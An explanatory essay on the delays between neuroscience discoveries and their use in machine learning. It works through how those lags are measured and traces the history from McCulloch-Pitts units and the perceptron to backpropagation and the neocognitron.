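# How long neuroscience findings take to reach machine learning

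## What counts as adopting a neuroscience finding, and how can the delay be measured?

Neuroscience is the study of the brain and the rest of the nervous system. Machine learning is a branch of computer science in which programs improve with data or experience instead of following rules that a person wrote in advance. Researchers in the two fields have traded ideas since the 1940s, and several standard machine learning methods are reputed to come from the brain, most obviously the artificial neural network. Popular accounts also trace image-recognition networks to recordings from the visual system, and programs that learn from reward to studies of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain.

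In some of these cases, decades passed between the discovery and the software. The delays matter for forecasts because some researchers expect the brain to guide the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can figure out and carry out the range of tasks that human adults can handle. *Neuroscience Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis et al., 2017) calls the human brain the only existing proof that such an intelligence is possible and recommends neuroscience as a source of new algorithms. If AGI needs further facts about the brain, its arrival depends partly on how fast those facts become working software. Past cases are among the few sources of evidence on that speed, though there are only a handful and their dates are disputed.

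### Brain-like AGI

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, defines "brain-like AGI" in *What's the problem & Why work on it now?* (revised 2024), the opening post of his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*. He assumes that certain ingredients in the brain and its environment give people general intelligence. In his scenario, researchers write code with similar ingredients, and the code can do the same kinds of intelligent things as people, for the same underlying reasons.

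Byrnes calls an AGI brain-like if its algorithms resemble the brain's. It need not simulate individual brain cells or be conscious. It also doesn't need a counterpart for every brain region. Some people born without a cerebellum, a large structure at the back of the brain, hold jobs and live independently, so engineers could probably leave out its functions. Whole brain emulation, the detailed simulation of an entire brain, is a different project. Byrnes also distinguishes brain-like AGI from "prosaic" AGI, which would work like today's most impressive deep neural networks. He thinks brain-like AGI has a good deal in common with systems that learn from reward and plan with a model of the world, but hardly anything in common with large language models.

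Byrnes's definition of brain-like AGI covers an algorithm whether its designers copied it from the brain or reinvented it independently. Slow adoption of neuroscience findings would therefore delay brain-like AGI only to the extent that engineers fail to find the same algorithms themselves. In *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering*, Byrnes estimates how long reverse-engineering might take, writing that a good enough understanding of the brain's learning algorithms could plausibly come within a decade or two, or could take longer.

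### Neurons, artificial networks and reward

A neuron is a cell that receives and sends signals. When its inputs push it past a threshold, it emits a spike, a brief all-or-nothing electrical pulse that travels along a fiber to other neurons. A synapse is the junction where one neuron acts on another. A spike arriving at a synapse makes the receiving neuron either more or less likely to emit a spike, and some synapses have a stronger effect than others. Synapse strengths change with experience, and most neuroscientists regard these changes as a main basis of learning. A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it emits per second.

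The artificial counterpart, a unit, is a small piece of arithmetic. It takes in numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here b is a constant that shifts the threshold. Suppose the weights are 2 and −2, b is zero, and f turns any negative sum into zero. Inputs of 1 and 0.5 then give an output of 1, while inputs of 0.5 and 1 give zero. A weight corresponds loosely to the strength of a synapse, and people usually read the output as a firing rate, which leaves out the timing of individual spikes. Neuro4ML, an online course on neuroscience for machine learning, calls the 1943 version of this model "not a terrible model" of networks of neurons, except that it misses much of how activity unfolds over time.

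A network has many such units, and the outputs of some are inputs to others. Training adjusts the weights to reduce an error. For example, a single weight of 2 and an input of 3 give an output of 6. If the correct answer is 9, the squared error is 9. Raising the weight to 2.1 gives an output of 6.3 and a squared error of 7.29, so the weight should go up. Gradient descent applies the same reasoning to all the weights at once. It computes how the error L changes with each weight, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers L. In symbols, θ becomes θ − α∇L(θ), where θ stands for the weights, ∇L for the slopes of L with respect to the weights, and α for the step size. In a network with several layers, backpropagation finds these slopes by computing how much each connection contributed to the error.

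This procedure needs a correct answer for every example. Reinforcement learning does without one. The program acts, and its surroundings return a reward, a number that is higher when things go well. Rewards often come late, so the program also estimates value, which is the total reward it can expect from a situation onward, with distant rewards usually counting for less:

V = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

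The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. A rat receives no reward at a junction in a maze, but if food worth 10 lies three steps ahead and γ is 0.9, the value of the junction is 0.81 × 10, or 8.1. A program that counted only immediate reward would rank that junction no higher than a dead end.

### Four dates, six delays

At least four dates can mark a neuroscience finding's path into machine learning. The finding date is the year someone first published the finding about the brain. The model date is the year someone first expressed the idea as an explicit computational model, with equations or a procedure that a machine could follow. The working date is the year a learning system first used the idea to solve a practical task, rather than in a demonstration on toy patterns. The wide-use date is the year the idea became standard in leading machine-learning systems. A lag is the time between two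 of these dates, and its length means little unless both dates are specified.

A hypothetical example shows how much the measured delay depends on what counts as adoption. In 1950, physiologists report neurons in a bat's brain that fire in response to an echo only when a second, fainter echo follows. In 1975, a theorist describes the finding in equations. In 1995, engineers use the equations in a sonar program that learns to tell fish from rocks well enough for a fishing fleet to use it. By 2000, every leading sonar system works this way.

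| Measured from | Measured to | Lag in years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding (1950) | Model (1975) | 25 |
| Finding (1950) | Working (1995) | 45 |
| Finding (1950) | Wide use (2000) | 50 |
| Model (1975) | Working (1995) | 20 |
| Model (1975) | Wide use (2000) | 25 |
| Working (1995) | Wide use (2000) | 5 |

The delay can be 50 years or 5, depending on which dates we compare. Both figures are correct, so people can choose the one that supports their claim that engineers ignore the brain or that they pick up good ideas quickly. For a forecast of brain-like AGI, the relevant lag runs from the finding to the working date, because it covers the whole route from a fact to a machine that uses it. The lag from the model to the working date is more useful for asking whether slow computers held an idea back, since somebody had already written the idea down by the time of the model.

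Medical researchers had the same trouble measuring how long discoveries take to reach patients. The usual figure is 17 years. Slote Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on such lags and found few that were comparable. Three estimates gave 17 years but measured different intervals. One added up results from separate studies of the stages between original research and use in practice. Another traced papers on newborn care back through four generations of citations. The third gave 17 years as the upper limit on the time between a drug's discovery and its sale. The reviewers suggest that the agreement may come in part from the records, because citation indexes and people's memories do not go back far enough to capture longer lags. A history of machine learning faces the same risk, since a delay looks shorter than it was when a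 precursor from before the digital archives has been forgotten.

The choice of start and end points can double the measured delay, even when everyone agrees on the facts. In *How long does biomedical research take?*, Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015) traced seven health measures from early research to adoption in the United Kingdom. For smoking, they counted 26 years from the first evidence of harm to a ban on television advertising, but 54 years to a wider advertising ban. They counted 39 years from the first evidence on passive smoking to widespread smoking bans. They concede that any starting point is to some extent arbitrary, and they looked for markers with an unambiguous date that other people could find in ordinary records. In drug development, patents and regulatory approvals provide such markers. Machine learning has no regulator that certifies an idea as standard, so the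 date of wide use is always a judgment and can easily be off by several years. The dates of the finding and the model are firmer because each rests on a publication, although an earlier publication may turn up.

Stages also overlap. In the study of screening for aneurysms of the main abdominal artery, Hanney and colleagues counted one stage as five years instead of seven, because the next trial began in 1989, two years before the previous trial's results came out. In neuroscience, a theorist or engineer may even describe a mechanism before anyone observes it in a brain. The lag from finding to model is then negative, and the finding cannot have inspired the model, however closely the two agree. Any average lag is also biased, because it leaves out findings that engineers never took up, which have no working date.

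### Four tests of influence

The time between a neuroscience finding and a later machine learning method is an adoption delay only if knowledge of the brain changed what engineers built. The finding coming first is not enough to show this. Four tests help, but each can mislead when used alone.

Under the citation test, a finding counts as adopted if the paper that introduced the method cites it. Anyone can check this, but authors sometimes cite neuroscience in an opening paragraph even though it didn't influence the method. They can also learn of an idea secondhand, from a model or a lecture, and never cite the original experiment. A citation is stronger evidence of adoption when it explains a particular design choice.

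A finding passes the testimony test if the method's inventors say that it guided them. A statement in the original paper is better evidence than an interview twenty years later, when the method is famous and its inventors may exaggerate its link to the brain because it makes a good story. Inventors may also play down a finding's influence to look original.

The mechanism test is whether the mechanism matches the biology, and the result depends on how closely one looks. Byrnes gives the analogy of the Wright brothers, who drew extensively on large soaring birds but left out the flapping and added propellers, which airships already had. Their design matches the birds well in its wings but not at all in its propulsion. Within machine learning, backpropagation does badly on this test, since Rumelhart and colleagues, whose 1986 paper Neuro4ML credits with the method, acknowledged that it was not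 biologically plausible. Even a good match does not prove contact between the fields, because two groups with the same problem may reach the same solution independently.

The hardest test is the counterfactual one, which requires judging whether the method would probably have appeared anyway, and how much later. Nobody can rerun history, so the answer is a probability. The best evidence that the method would have appeared anyway is its independent invention by people who had no interest in the brain. Older work in mathematics or engineering that was already heading toward the method also counts.

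The tests might give these results for the invented sonar program. The engineers of 1995 cite the theorist's equations but not the recordings from bats, though they write that bats gave them the idea. Their program compares pairs of echoes as the neurons do, but it processes them in fixed time steps, which bats don't do. In 1996 a radar laboratory that knew nothing about bats publishes the same method. The finding did influence the program, and the lag from finding to working date was 45 years, but without the bats the method would have appeared perhaps one year later. A long delay can therefore go with a very small contribution.

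This helps explain why informed people disagree about the historical record. Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, concludes that the brain inspired AI researchers only loosely and that ideas flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience. AI papers that cite a lot of neuroscience do not refute him, because his claim is about what the cited work contributed.

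### Measurements, theories and animal psychology

The phrase "a discovery about the brain" covers three kinds of source, which popular accounts often fail to distinguish. One is a measurement. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual system that respond to light only within a small area, called the cell's receptive field. Other researchers can check this observation by recording from such cells with an electrode.

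A theory about the brain goes beyond measurements to explain what the measured activity is for. Recordings show that some dopamine neurons change their firing when a reward arrives or fails to arrive. One interpretation is that this firing represents a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward that had been predicted. This interpretation is well supported, but its vocabulary comes from mathematical work on learning, much of it by computer scientists.

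Animal psychology produces findings about behavior, which require no knowledge of the brain. In work published in 1898, the psychologist Edward Thorndike put animals in cages with latches of varying difficulty and timed their escapes over repeated trials. Their times fell with practice, and the Neuro4ML course compares the resulting curves to the training curves of modern programs. The course rightly describes this work as more animal psychology than neuroscience, since Thorndike observed behavior and recorded no neurons. Alan Turing's learning machine of 1948 is harder to classify. It made tentative choices permanent after a "pleasure" signal and cancelled them after "pain". Turing presented it as a model of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, but its learning rule is a form of reward and punishment.

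Adam Marblestone's essay in Asterisk magazine, *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, shows how easy it is to confuse the categories. It says that DeepMind's 2013 program for learning Atari video games partly echoed dopamine-based learning and hippocampal replay, in which the brain rehearses past experience. Researchers have measured cells in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, repeating earlier patterns of activity, but the claim that the animal learns from this repetition is a theory. For dopamine, the essay discusses recordings alongside temporal-difference learning, an algorithm for estimating value. A reader could conclude that all of this was one discovery that engineers then copied.

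Treating a psychology result as a neuroscience finding changes the measured delay. The Atari program came 115 years after Thorndike's cage experiments, but only about 15 to 30 years after the dopamine experiments of the 1980s and 1990s. Only a measurement of the nervous system can set a finding date, and a theory sets a model date if someone wrote it out as an explicit computation. Thorndike's result sets neither date, even if the method turns out to have come from it, because psychology's influence isn't evidence of how fast neuroscience findings reach machine learning.

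## How did the model neuron become a multilayer network that learns?

In 1943, researchers had a model of the neuron but no way to train it. They later guessed at how synapses learn and built a machine with one trainable layer. By 1986, 43 years after the first model, they had a practical method for training several layers of such units together. Biology contributed a great deal to the early work but very little to the final steps.

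### The threshold unit

The historian Abraham, in *(Physio)logical Circuits*, traces the model neuron to a collaboration between Warren McCulloch, a neuropsychiatrist, and Walter Pitts, a mathematician. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, made five assumptions about nerve cells. A neuron fires completely or not at all. It fires when a fixed number of its synapses receive impulses within a brief window, which they put at less than a quarter of a millisecond. The only delay that matters is the one at the synapse. A single active inhibitory synapse keeps the neuron silent, whatever its other inputs are doing. Finally, the wiring never changes. In symbols:

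y = 1 if x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≥ θ and no inhibitory input is active; otherwise y = 0

Each x is 1 if that excitatory input is firing and 0 if it is silent, and θ is the threshold. With two excitatory inputs and θ = 2, the unit fires only when both inputs fire, which makes it an AND gate. Lowering θ to 1 turns it into an OR gate. With one excitatory input, one inhibitory input and θ = 1, the unit fires only when the excitatory input is firing and the inhibitory input is silent.

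McCulloch and Pitts proved that networks of such units can compute any expression built from AND, OR and NOT, unless it requires a neuron to fire when all the inputs have been silent. As an example, they designed a circuit that reproduces an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for only a moment, but only cold if the contact lasts longer. The circuit uses a handful of units with the right delays.

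McCulloch and Pitts based their model neuron on physiology and their proof on mathematical logic. They cited then-recent evidence that inhibition can take less than a millisecond, too fast to involve intermediate neurons, which is why their model has synapses that inhibit directly. The central fact, the all-or-none principle, was older. The British physiologist Edgar Adrian had published experiments on it in nerve in 1914. McCulloch and Pitts knew that real neurons change in ways their model leaves out. They wrote that temporary shifts in a neuron's responsiveness depend on continuous electrical and chemical variables, and they described learning as an enduring change that can survive sleep and even coma.

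McCulloch and Pitts discussed learning only briefly. They supposed that a nerve ending that at first cannot excite a neuron becomes a working synapse if it is active when the neuron fires. They then proved that a fixed network with loops could produce the same behavior, and set learning aside.

### Hebb's conjecture

The Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb made a similar idea famous in 1949, in *The Organization of Behavior*. He proposed that when one cell repeatedly helps to fire another, some growth or chemical change makes the first cell better at firing the second. Hebb put this in words. Later modelers usually write it as:

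Δwᵢ = η xᵢ y

Here Δwᵢ is the change in the weight of input i, xᵢ is the activity of that input, y is the activity of the receiving unit, and η is a small positive number that sets the speed of learning. If activities are either 0 or 1 and η is 0.1, the weight rises by 0.1 when both cells fire and otherwise stays the same. Because the weight can never fall, modelers have to add some form of decay or competition. The rule also doesn't compare the output with a correct answer, so it strengthens whatever the network already does.

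Hebb had no measurement of a synapse behaving this way. Bliss and Lømo (1973) provided the evidence 24 years after his book, in *Long-lasting potentiation of synaptic transmission in the dentate area*. They stimulated a bundle of fibers leading into the hippocampus of anesthetized rabbits, either at 10 to 20 pulses per second for 10 to 15 seconds or at 100 pulses per second for three or four seconds. In 15 of 18 rabbits, a single test pulse then produced a stronger or faster response than before, and the effect lasted between 30 minutes and 10 hours.

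Even Bliss and Lømo's results only partly supported Hebb's proposal. The component of the response that reflects synaptic input grew in 43% of the experiments, and they suggested that both more efficient synapses and more excitable receiving cells were involved. They also stimulated only the incoming fibers, so they did not test Hebb's condition that both cells must be active together.

*NeuroAI*, The Transmitter's history of the two fields, credits neuroscientists such as Hebb with the idea that a network learns by changing its synapses, and calls that idea central to modern AI. The perceptron's inventor confirmed this influence. But Hebb was a psychologist, and his idea was still a hypothesis when engineers adopted it. Physiologists did not have evidence for it until 15 years after the perceptron was invented.

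### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, thought that logical models of the brain depended too much on exact wiring. In *The Perceptron* (1958), he assumed that an animal's connections are largely random at birth and that experience organizes them. He analyzed his model with probability theory because symbolic logic does not suit a system whose precise structure nobody knows.

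A simple perceptron has a retina of light-sensitive points, a set of association units, and a few response units that give the answer. Each association unit receives signals from random points on the retina, adds the excitatory ones, subtracts the inhibitory ones, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. The connections from the retina stay fixed. Learning changes each association unit's "value", which is roughly the strength of the signal it sends to the response units.

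In the 1958 version of the perceptron, an experimenter shows a pattern and forces the desired response, and the active association units gain value. This is close to Hebb's idea. In one variant, the active units gain value at the expense of the inactive ones, as if they were competing for nutrients. In another, reward raises the values of the units that produce the current response, and punishment lowers them.

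Textbooks often attach a different rule to the perceptron, one that changes the weights only when the answer is wrong. That rule is not in the 1958 paper. Rosenblatt (1962), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, defines the error as the desired response minus the obtained one and corrects the active connections accordingly. In modern notation:

wᵢ becomes wᵢ + η(t − y)xᵢ

The target t is the correct answer, and y is what the unit produced. A unit that fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero, with both weights at 1 and b at −0.5, computes OR. We want it to compute AND. The input (1, 0) gives a sum of 0.5, so the unit fires when it should stay silent, and the error is −1. With η = 0.5, w₁ falls to 0.5. The constant b, which we treat as the weight of an input that is always 1, falls to −1. The unit now gives the right answer for all four inputs.

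Hebb's rule would instead have raised w₁ to 1.5, because the first input was active and the unit fired. That would have made the same mistake more likely next time. If a teacher had forced the output to the correct value of zero, Hebb's rule would have left the weights unchanged, since the product xᵢy would be zero.

If any set of adjustable weights solves the problem, the error-correcting rule is guaranteed to find one after a finite number of corrections. In 1960, Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff, engineers at Stanford, published a closely related rule that uses the size of the error, measured before the threshold is applied.

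The Cornell group also built a laboratory demonstration machine, the Mark I, with 512 association units and eight response units. Rosenblatt reports that it learned all 26 letters of the alphabet in fixed positions, which was about the limit of its capacity. It reached only about 85% accuracy on two typefaces at once, and on a task that hard, moving a letter from its learned position would likely make the machine misidentify it.

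By Rosenblatt's account, neuroscience strongly influenced the perceptron. He called it "first and foremost a brain model", and he began by looking for a mechanism behind the findings of Karl Lashley, a psychologist whose experiments suggested that a memory is spread over much of the cortex. Similarly, removing some of a perceptron's association units slightly impairs all the learned responses instead of deleting one. Rosenblatt also named Hebb as an inspiration, though in *The Perceptron* he described Hebb's physiology as more of a suggestion than a working model. The error correction did not come from neuroscience. Rosenblatt did not derive it from any recording of a nerve cell, and it requires an outside control system that already has the right answers.

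### The limit of one trainable layer

Exclusive or, or XOR, is a function of two inputs that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A single threshold unit that receives the two inputs directly cannot compute it, whatever its weights. Suppose again that the unit fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero. XOR then makes four demands:

| Input | Required output | Condition on the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
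| (0, 0) | 0 | b ≤ 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | w₁ + b > 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | w₂ + b > 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b is zero or negative, w₁ + w₂ + b is also above zero, which contradicts the last row.

Adding one "hidden" unit between input and output lets the network compute XOR. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes a network whose hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only when both inputs do. Its connection to the output unit has a weight of −2. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and also receives each input directly with a weight of 1. Either input alone turns it on, but both together give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it stays off. The networks of 1943 could also compute XOR, since it can be built from OR and "one but not the other".

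Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) proved limits on what perceptrons with a fixed layer of association units and one trainable layer can compute. If each association unit receives only a limited part of the image, the perceptron cannot tell, for instance, whether the number of lit points is odd or even, or whether a figure is all in one piece. These limits are serious and the mathematics is sound, but the result is narrower than the book's reputation for having proved that neural networks were a dead end.

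Minsky and Papert doubted that extending the perceptron to more layers would lead anywhere, but they did not prove that multilayer networks share the single-layer perceptron's limits. As Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledge, Minsky and Papert themselves pointed out that a large enough hidden layer can support any mapping from inputs to outputs. The field still lacked a learning rule for hidden units as dependable as the perceptron's rule for a single layer.

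Rosenblatt had already tried this. His 1962 book has a section on "back-propagating error correction", a procedure that starts from the error at the response units and works back toward the retina. The experimenter knows what a response unit should have done but not what an association unit should have done, so the procedure relies on chance. If an active association unit is contributing to an error, the procedure marks it, with some probability, for switching off. If an inactive one might have helped, it is marked, with another probability, for switching on. Rosenblatt proved that the procedure eventually finds a solution if one exists, but the proof puts no bound on how long that takes.

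### How backpropagation assigns the error

Backpropagation uses calculus rather than chance to adjust the weights. It needs the slope of the error with respect to every weight, and those slopes exist only if a small change in a unit's input makes a small change in its output. An all-or-none unit doesn't meet this condition because its output stays constant until the input crosses the threshold, and then it jumps. In their 1986 chapter, Rumelhart and colleagues therefore mostly used the smooth logistic function, h = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the unit's total input. Its slope is h(1 − h). To make multilayer networks trainable, they had to give up the all-or-none property of nerve cells that McCulloch and Pitts had started from. They chose the logistic function for its derivative, although its output can also be interpreted as a firing rate.

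Suppose a small network has one input, two hidden units, A and B, and one output unit that only adds up what it receives. The input is 1, and both weights from the input are zero, so both hidden units output 0.5. A connects to the output unit with weight 3 and B with weight −1. The network's output is 1.5 − 0.5, or 1. The correct answer is 2, so the error signal at the output is 2 − 1, or 1.

Backpropagation finds a hidden unit's share of the error by multiplying the output's error signal by the weight connecting the two units and by the hidden unit's slope, which here is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The weight from the input changes by this share times the input times the step size, which is 0.4 in this example.

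| Hidden unit | Weight to output | Share of the error | Weight from input, before | Weight from input, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 1 × 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 | 0 | 0.3 |
| B | −1 | 1 × (−1) × 0.25 = −0.25 | 0 | −0.1 |

A should become more active because it raises the output, and B less active because it lowers it. The two weights to the output also change. Each increases by 0.2, which is the step size times the output's error times the hidden unit's activity, so they become 3.2 and −0.8. When the network runs again, its output is about 1.46, almost halfway from the old answer to the right one.

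With several output units, a hidden unit adds up the shares it gets from all of them. With more layers, the same calculation is repeated, going back one layer at a time. Rumelhart and colleagues note that the backward pass takes only about as much computation as the forward pass. The method is not guaranteed to find the best weights, since it could get stuck at a point where every small change increases the error. Their simulations suggested that this rarely mattered in practice.

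### Did neuroscience contribute to backpropagation?

The mathematics was developed before 1986, outside the study of neurons. In his 1970 master's thesis, the Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa published a method for working backward through a long computation to find how each step affects the result. He wanted to know how rounding errors build up in a computer. Engineers who calculated flight paths had used related methods around 1960.

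Paul Werbos developed the idea in his 1974 Harvard doctoral thesis, on prediction in the behavioral sciences, and later applied it to neural networks. Werbos has said that he got the idea of a backward flow from Sigmund Freud's theory of psychic energy, which makes it a little harder to say that the brain played no part. But Freud's theory was speculation about the mind, and no one had measured such a flow in a nervous system.

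The 1986 group had closer ties to the study of the brain. The psychologist Jay McClelland, who worked with David Rumelhart and Geoffrey Hinton, recalls in Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine* (2024) that they wanted to model human thought, for example how people recognize letters more easily inside words. Recordings from single neurons in cat cortex had helped persuade him that perception is continuous and sensitive to context, which rule-based theories did not capture. So neuroscience helped keep some researchers interested in networks. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, a 1986 companion paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, still describes the units as "neurone-like".

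According to McClelland, the learning rule began with Hinton's suggestion that Rumelhart treat reducing error as an explicit goal and derive a procedure to reach it, and Rumelhart then worked out how to send the error backward. McClelland told Stanford HAI that "no one ever thought it captured an accurate view of how the brain works." He was recalling events from almost 40 years earlier, but his account fits the 1986 chapter, where the derivation applies the chain rule from calculus.

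Backpropagation would almost certainly have appeared without any one of these people. Rumelhart and colleagues credit David Parker with an independent derivation in 1985 and say that Yann Le Cun had studied a roughly similar scheme that year. Including Linnainmaa and Werbos, at least five people or groups reached much the same calculation within 16 years.

### The weight transport problem

Neurons could not run backpropagation as the 1986 papers describe it. In the example above, unit A's share of the error depends on the strength of its connection to the output, which is 3. In a brain, that strength belongs to a synapse on another cell, and signals cross a synapse mostly in one direction. No known mechanism carries information about the strength back to cell A.

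A second set of fibers could carry the error back, but its synapses would need to match the forward ones. When the forward weight rose from 3 to 3.2, the return weight would have to rise to 3.2 too, and the same would be true of every other connection in the network. Anatomists have not found a return network matched in this way. Stephen Grossberg raised this difficulty in 1987, and it is now called the weight transport problem. Rosenblatt had insisted in 1962 that corrections use only local information, but his definition of "local" let a unit use the values of its outgoing connections, so his procedure has the same problem.

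Backpropagation differs from the brain in other ways too. It alternates between a forward pass and a backward pass, whereas in the brain, as McClelland points out, activity itself runs in both directions. Its error signals also have to be positive or negative and stay separate from ordinary activity. Brains could still do something with a similar effect. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues found in 2016 that small networks can learn even when fixed random weights carry the error back, although the method does poorly in very deep networks.

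### Dates and lags

A reasonable working date is 1989, when Le Cun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a convolutional network on handwritten digits from real mail. If the Mark I's letter recognition counts as a practical task, the working date of the first two ideas in the table would be near 1960.

| Idea | Finding date | Model date | Working date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All-or-none threshold unit | 1914 | 1943 | 1989 |
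| Learning by changing synapses | 1973 | 1958 | 1989 |
| Backpropagation | None | 1970 | 1989 |

The threshold unit took 29 years to go from finding to model and another 46 to reach its working date. A shorter figure for the first step is also defensible, because McCulloch and Pitts used evidence on fast inhibition while it was still new. For synaptic learning, the model came 15 years before the finding, so the 1973 experiment cannot have inspired the perceptron. The 16 years from that experiment to 1989 are coincidental and do not measure adoption.

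Backpropagation has no single discovery date, so the length of the delay depends on the starting point. A practical network appeared in 1989, 19 years after Linnainmaa's thesis and three years after the 1986 papers. Backpropagation came into wide use around 2012, when Hinton and his students trained a large network on a big collection of labeled photographs, using computers that Stanford HAI describes as many orders of magnitude more powerful than Rumelhart's.

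The longest delay came after the biology was already in the model. By 1962, Rosenblatt had threshold units, a hidden layer and the plan of sending errors backward. He lacked a smooth unit and the chain rule, neither of which required experiments on neurons.

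## How long did visual receptive fields take to become working image recognition?

Backpropagation adjusts a network's weights, but someone must first decide which units connect to which. For images, the most influential wiring plan has been the convolutional network, which applies the same small filter at every position. It is more clearly inspired by the brain than backpropagation is, because its designers took much of the plan from a theory about the visual system of cats. About 30 years passed between the first experiment behind that theory and a convolutional network that could read handwriting from real mail.

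### Recordings from the cat's visual cortex

Signals from the retina pass through a relay deep in the brain, the lateral geniculate body, to the visual cortex at the back of the head. In 1953 Stephen Kuffler reported that the cat's retinal output cells, at the start of this path, have round receptive fields. Light in the center raises a cell's firing rate and light in the surrounding ring lowers it, or the other way round.

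In *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) studied what the cortex does with these signals by recording from 24 anesthetized cats, which were given a muscle relaxant to keep their eyes still. They pushed a fine tungsten electrode into the cortex until it picked up a single cell, then shone small spots of light on different parts of the retina and marked where a spot raised or lowered the cell's firing. They studied 45 cells thoroughly, for two to nine hours each.

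The excitatory and inhibitory regions of these cells' fields lay side by side, and usually at least one was long and narrow. None of the fields was round. One cell fired strongly in response to a vertical slit of light one degree wide and eight degrees tall, but not at all when the slit was horizontal. (A degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length.) A spot of light large enough to cover a whole field usually had no effect, because the two kinds of region cancelled each other.

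Simple arithmetic reproduces this behavior. Suppose a cell has a one-pixel inhibitory region on the left and a one-pixel excitatory region on the right. Its response is the brightness on the right minus the brightness on the left, or zero if that is negative. Uniform light gives 1 − 1 = 0, and an edge that is dark on the left and light on the right gives 1 − 0 = 1.

Three years later, *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1962) described 303 cells from 40 more cats. It classified 233 as "simple", meaning that a map of the cell's excitatory and inhibitory regions could roughly predict its response to other shapes. The other 70 were "complex", meaning that such maps could not predict their responses. One complex cell responded to a horizontal slit almost anywhere within a field three degrees across. It was as sensitive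 to orientation as a simple cell, but not to exact position.

Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell receives signals from several simple cells that respond to the same orientation at slightly different positions. An edge at that orientation anywhere in the area they cover then excites at least one simple cell, which excites the complex cell. The table shows the subtraction above for each neighboring pair in a row of six pixels, and the complex cell takes the largest result.

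| Row of pixels | Five simple cells | Complex cell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 0 1 1 1 1 | 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 |
| 0 0 0 1 1 1 | 0 0 1 0 0 | 1 |
| 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 |

When an edge moves slightly, a different simple cell responds but a complex cell's output stays the same. Hubel and Wiesel speculated that further stages of this kind could let an animal recognize a shape wherever it appears. Otherwise the brain might need thousands of cells for each shape, one for every position on the retina.

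They called the wiring scheme tentative and warned against taking it literally. They had measured the two kinds of response, but the hierarchy, which is mainly what engineers later borrowed, was a theory about how one kind produces the other.

### The neocognitron

Kunihiko Fukushima, who worked at the research laboratories of NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, published a multilayer network called the cognitron in 1975. It treated a letter in a new position as a new pattern. In *Neocognitron*, Fukushima (1980) addressed this problem by arranging the network according to Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy.

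The neocognitron alternates layers of S-cells, which correspond to simple cells, with layers of C-cells, which correspond to complex cells. Each S-cell detects a particular feature in a small patch of the layer below. Each C-cell receives signals from a group of S-cells that detect the same feature in neighboring places, and it responds strongly if at least one of them does. After three such pairs of layers, the receptive field of a single C-cell covers the entire image.

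To recognize a capital A, for example, S-cells in the first layer detect different parts of the letter, such as its pointed top. S-cells in the next layer respond only when these parts appear in roughly the right arrangement, with some leeway because the C-cells in between tolerate small shifts. Each pair of layers adds a little more tolerance, so the network can recognize an A that is shifted, stretched or slightly bent.

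Fukushima organized the S-cells into sheets called planes and required all the cells in a plane to have the same incoming weights, which each cell applied to a different part of the image. The first S-layer had 24 planes of 16 × 16 cells, and each cell took input from a 5 × 5 patch. The layer therefore had up to 153,600 excitatory connections but only 600 (24 × 25) separate weights.

The network learned these weights without a teacher and without backpropagation. Each time Fukushima showed it a pattern, the program went through four steps:

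1. In each small region of the image, it compared the S-cells of all the planes and picked the one with the strongest response.
2. If a plane had several winners in different regions, it kept only the strongest, which became the plane's representative.
3. It strengthened the representative's connections from inputs that were active.
4. It made the same changes to every other cell in the plane.

For the excitatory connections, the change is:

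Δa(v) = q × c(v) × u(v)

Here a(v) is the weight from the input at position v in the patch, u(v) is that input's activity, c(v) is a fixed number that shrinks toward the edge of the patch, and q sets the speed of learning. Like Hebb's rule, this rule uses neither correct answers nor an error signal. The competition in the first two steps keeps different planes from learning the same feature.

Fukushima simulated the network and showed it the digits 0 to 4, 20 times each, in random positions. By the end, each digit activated exactly one C-cell in the last layer, and that cell was different for each digit. The network also recognized examples that he had moved, distorted or covered with some noise. In another experiment, it learned to tell X, Y, T and Z apart, although these letters share many of their strokes.

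The neocognitron succeeded with all ten digits only if Fukushima adjusted the parameters properly and presented the patterns skillfully, and small deviations critically affected the result. He suspected that 24 planes per layer were too few, but his computer lacked the memory for more. He reported no error rate on a large set of new examples. The neocognitron therefore sets the model date for this idea, not the working date, although he expected it to be very useful to engineers.

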